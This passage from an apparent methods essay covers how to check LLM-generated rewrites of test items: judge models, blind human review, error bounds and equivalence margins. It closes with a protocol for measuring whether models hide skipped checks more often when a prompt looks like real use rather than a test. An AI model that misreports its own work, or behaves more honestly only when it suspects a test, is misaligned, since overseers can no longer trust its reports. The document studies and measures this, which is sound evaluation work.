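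They also rejected about half of the good edits, which wastes effort and may leave an unrepresentative set of easy pairs. They let through 52–88% of minor changes of fact. In one of the four main settings, the edits added or removed a negation in product reviews. Two models rechecked the accepted edits and flagged 12–22% for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for breaking the text. One of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, had written these edits.

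When errors are rare, the choice of judge can greatly change the measured error rate. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked whether Claude's paraphrases of people's tweets kept the meaning. They accepted 94.8% on average, but their acceptance rates differed by 5.6 points. This implies that GPT-4.1 rejected about 2.4% of the paraphrases and Gemini rejected about 8.0%, more than three times as many.

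### The case for using the same model twice

Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, instead defends using the same model to write and check the rewrites. He studies how the language of company presentations affects financial analysts' forecasts. Llama 3 70B rewrites each presentation to sound, for example, more confident, more uncertain or more positive, and is supposed to keep the figures the same. A second instance of the model then decides whether the rewrite succeeded. Matera argues that human checks are slow and subjective, and that using one model family for both jobs makes the comparison more reliable because the two instances represent meaning in the same way.

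Using Llama as both rewriter and judge is a weakness if both instances make the same mistake about what a rewrite may change. Matera instructs Llama to highlight risks for "uncertainty" and to give clear expectations about the future for "guidance". An analyst would treat a newly mentioned risk or a more specific forecast as information, not as style. If Llama adds these as part of the requested style, the instance that judges the rewrites will probably accept them. A single judge does apply one standard throughout, and nobody could read every rewrite of presentations that average about 3,000 words, but people could have read a random sample to check for such additions.

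A judge may still not be independent of the rewriter even if it is a different model. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini check them, but all three come from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that using a judge from the same company does little harm on average, but choosing one from another company would be a simple precaution, particularly if the target models also come from OpenAI.

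### What human reviewers notice

The best evidence on human review comes from research on adversarial rewrites, which reword a text to make a classifier fail without changing how people read it. Early checks were small and encouraging. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, people labeled 100 reworded film reviews and 100 reworded inference pairs. Their labels matched the originals 92% of the time for the reviews and 85% for the pairs.

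*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine rewriting programs. Participants labelled reviews as positive or negative without seeing the other version of the same text. They gave the expected label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the rewrites. About 28% of the rewrites therefore received a different label, but people also misread or disputed about 11% of the originals, so rewriting accounts for a drop of only about 17 points.

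Two of the programs scored 55.4%, close to guessing, while TextFooler scored 85.9%, not significantly below the originals. The optimistic early result for TextFooler largely held up, but it was weak evidence about the other programs, so each new rewriter, or new set of instructions for it, needs its own check.

Selecting rewrites for their effect on a model makes changes in meaning more common. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) started with an ordinary paraphrasing model, and the original label was still correct for every output that people checked. After the paraphrasing model was trained to fool a classifier, it succeeded about eight times as often on one test set, but the original label was still correct for only 59% of its successful rewrites. An easy way to change a classifier's answer is to change the text so that a different answer is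 correct. The same risk arises when evaluators write several versions of a safety prompt and keep the one that a probe or a target model responds to most.

Reviewers also need a precise question. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), 36 of 50 supposedly harmless paraphrases passed a strict standard and 43 passed a lenient one. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked three annotators whether two prompts required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, although the prompts had scored as very similar on automatic measures. The paper considers this highly equivalent, but an average of 76 could hide a few prompts that set a different task, which would be a concern in a safety test.

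Blind review prevents reviewers from seeing what they expect. The forms in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) label the two texts only A and B, with the answer key in a separate file. The reviewer first decides which text has which style, then records separately whether each text kept the event and the sentiment. When a rewrite is meant to change the task, it is even better to show each reviewer only one version and ask what the model is supposed to do. A reviewer who sees a role-play beside a request for advice may notice that the story is the same and miss that the task is different.

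### How many items to check

If evaluators check a random sample of n rewrites and find none faulty, they can be 95% confident that the share of faulty rewrites is below about 3/n. This is because, when a share p of the rewrites is faulty, the sample contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share s, the bound rises to 3/(ns):

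| Items checked, no errors found | Reviewers notice every error | Reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 150 | 2% | 4% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Evaluators can estimate s, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting errors among the items. This share varies by type of error. Klein's judges missed up to 88% of minor factual changes, so s was as low as 0.12. If judges with that s found no errors in 300 items, about 8% of the rewrites could still contain a changed fact. If reviewers consider a type of change acceptable, s is zero for that type and no sample is large enough to detect it. Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 of their role-play rewrites, which removed sampling error, but they still passed rewrites that replaced acting with advice.

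For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, six people who had not helped write the items audited 150 of them. Two reviewers checked each item, and 149 items passed both checks. If the remaining item is a real error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3.1%. The bound is much looser for some categories, which contributed only 15 items to the audit. Even if all 15 items in a category are correct, its upper bound is 18%.

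Even a low overall error rate can spoil a result if the errors are concentrated in the pairs where the model changes its answer. Suppose 2% of 1,000 pairs are faulty, and the target model changes its answer on 40 pairs. If all 20 faulty pairs are among those 40, half of the apparent effect comes from bad rewrites. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can spot flaws inserted into research designs, shows that this is a realistic concern. Human reviewers checked 79 items that all three of the strongest models had missed and judged only 52 of them valid.

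It makes sense to check a larger share of the pairs on which the answers differ, as long as reviewers don't know which pairs these are. Removing faulty pairs from that group alone would shrink any effect, real or not, so evaluators also need to review a random sample of the other pairs by the same standard and weight the two groups by size.

Human review can also correct a judge model instead of replacing it. In the simplest version, the judge scores every item and people score a random sample. Evaluators then take the average human score minus the average judge score on that sample, and add it to the judge's overall average. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a more efficient method in which people audit 5–15% of the items. In simulations, its conclusions remained valid even when all the judges were biased, shared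 most of their errors, or failed together on the same 8% of items, though people had to label more items when the judges were poor. The method relies on random sampling and assumes that the human labels are correct.

### Showing that two versions are equally hard

Reviewers can't judge difficulty by reading, so evaluators have to compare scores on the two versions. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a test on a small sample will rarely find one. Equivalence testing with two one-sided tests (TOST) instead requires evidence that the difference is small. Evaluators choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it.

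The result then depends on the margin, the largest difference that still counts as equal. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 percentage points. By that standard, the two languages were equally hard for all 12 models that scored high enough to compare, yet four of those models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A ten-point margin may be fine for sorting puzzles into easy, medium and hard, but it is too wide to rule out a five-point effect from a rewrite.

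Other studies justify their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was about a fifth of a standard deviation and smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. Fixing the margin before seeing the results matters more than the exact number, because some margin will always be wide enough to pass the test.

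An equivalence margin should be narrow enough that some comparisons can fail. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared models on 635 items with a margin of 5 points. One model passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. Another would have needed a margin of 12 points, and the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed 7, so the paper did not claim equivalence in either case.

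The sample size depends on how often answers change. If 15% of answers differ between the versions but the changes cancel out, evaluators need about 510 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. Showing equivalence within 3 points with the same probability takes about 1,430 pairs.

### A protocol for one alignment evaluation

Suppose evaluators want to know whether models are less honest about their own mistakes when a prompt looks like ordinary use. Each of 600 items shows the model a log of a job it was supposed to do. The log reveals that it skipped some checks, and the user asks whether the work is finished. The originals have headings and numbered questions, and look like a test. The evaluation could run as follows:

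1. For each item, the evaluators write down what must stay the same: the user's request, the checks that ran and the ones that didn't, the harm that could follow, and the fact that the model is reporting on its own work. They also list the signs of a test that should disappear.
2. Three rewriters from different companies each write two versions of every item directly from the original. One looks like ordinary use. The other is a control that changes about as much text in the same style but still looks like a test.
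3. Four target models answer every version. Three come from the same companies as the rewriters and one comes from elsewhere.
4. A program compares the numbers in each version with the list. A judge model from a fifth company reads one version at a time and fills in the facts, the task and the stakes, without seeing the original.
5. People review a random sample of 300 pairs, 100 from each rewriter, along with some planted errors. Each reviewer sees only one version of an item and writes down what the model has to do, what is at stake and what an honest answer would contain.
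6. Someone who sees only that version writes its reference answers. An answer that was honest in the original may be incomplete in the rewrite, or may reveal something that the new user already knows.
7. The evaluators set two margins in advance: 5 points for honesty, and 3 points for a simple question about which checks ran. The second question measures whether the versions are equally easy to understand.

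The main comparison is between the realistic version and the control written by the same rewriter. This comparison doesn't remove the effect of a habit that appears only in realistic versions, such as making the user sound friendlier. So the evaluators should also compare the length and tone of the two versions. If the difference is large, they should add a friendly version that still looks like a test.

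Using several rewriters shows whether a result depends on one of them. The invented figures below are changes in the rate of honest answers, in percentage points, from the control to the realistic version:

| Rewriter | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | −9 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Company B | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Company C | −2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

With only the first rewriter, target A would look far less honest in ordinary use than the other models. With the other rewriters, its change is 2 or 3 points, about the same as for every other model. The extra 6 points appear only when the rewriter and the target come from the same company, so they reflect the pairing more than target A's honesty.

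The model that scores the answers needs a separate check on each version. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about tests that compare several conditions, because a scorer with good overall accuracy may be more reliable in one condition than in another. Suppose a target model lies in 30% of its answers to both versions, and the scorer misses 10% of the lies in the control and 30% in the realistic version. The measured rates will be 27% and 21%, a six-point gap, even though the true rates are equal. People should therefore label a random sample of answers from each version.

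If the reviewers find no errors in the 300 pairs and notice 80% of the planted ones, the upper bound on faulty pairs is about 1.3% overall and 3.8% for each rewriter. Faulty pairs could therefore create a false difference of up to 3.8 points for a single rewriter. That could account for all of a measured 2-point change, making it too small to interpret, but not for all of a 9-point change.

With 600 pairs and 15% of answers changing, the 90% interval extends about 2.6 points on either side of the estimate. If the whole interval lies within the 5-point margin, the evaluators can report that realism made no difference large enough to matter for that target and rewriter. If it lies entirely outside the margin, and answers to the simple question show that the versions are equally easy to understand, they have good evidence of a real change in honesty. If it crosses the margin, the question remains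 open, and the evaluators need to write more items rather than widen the margin.
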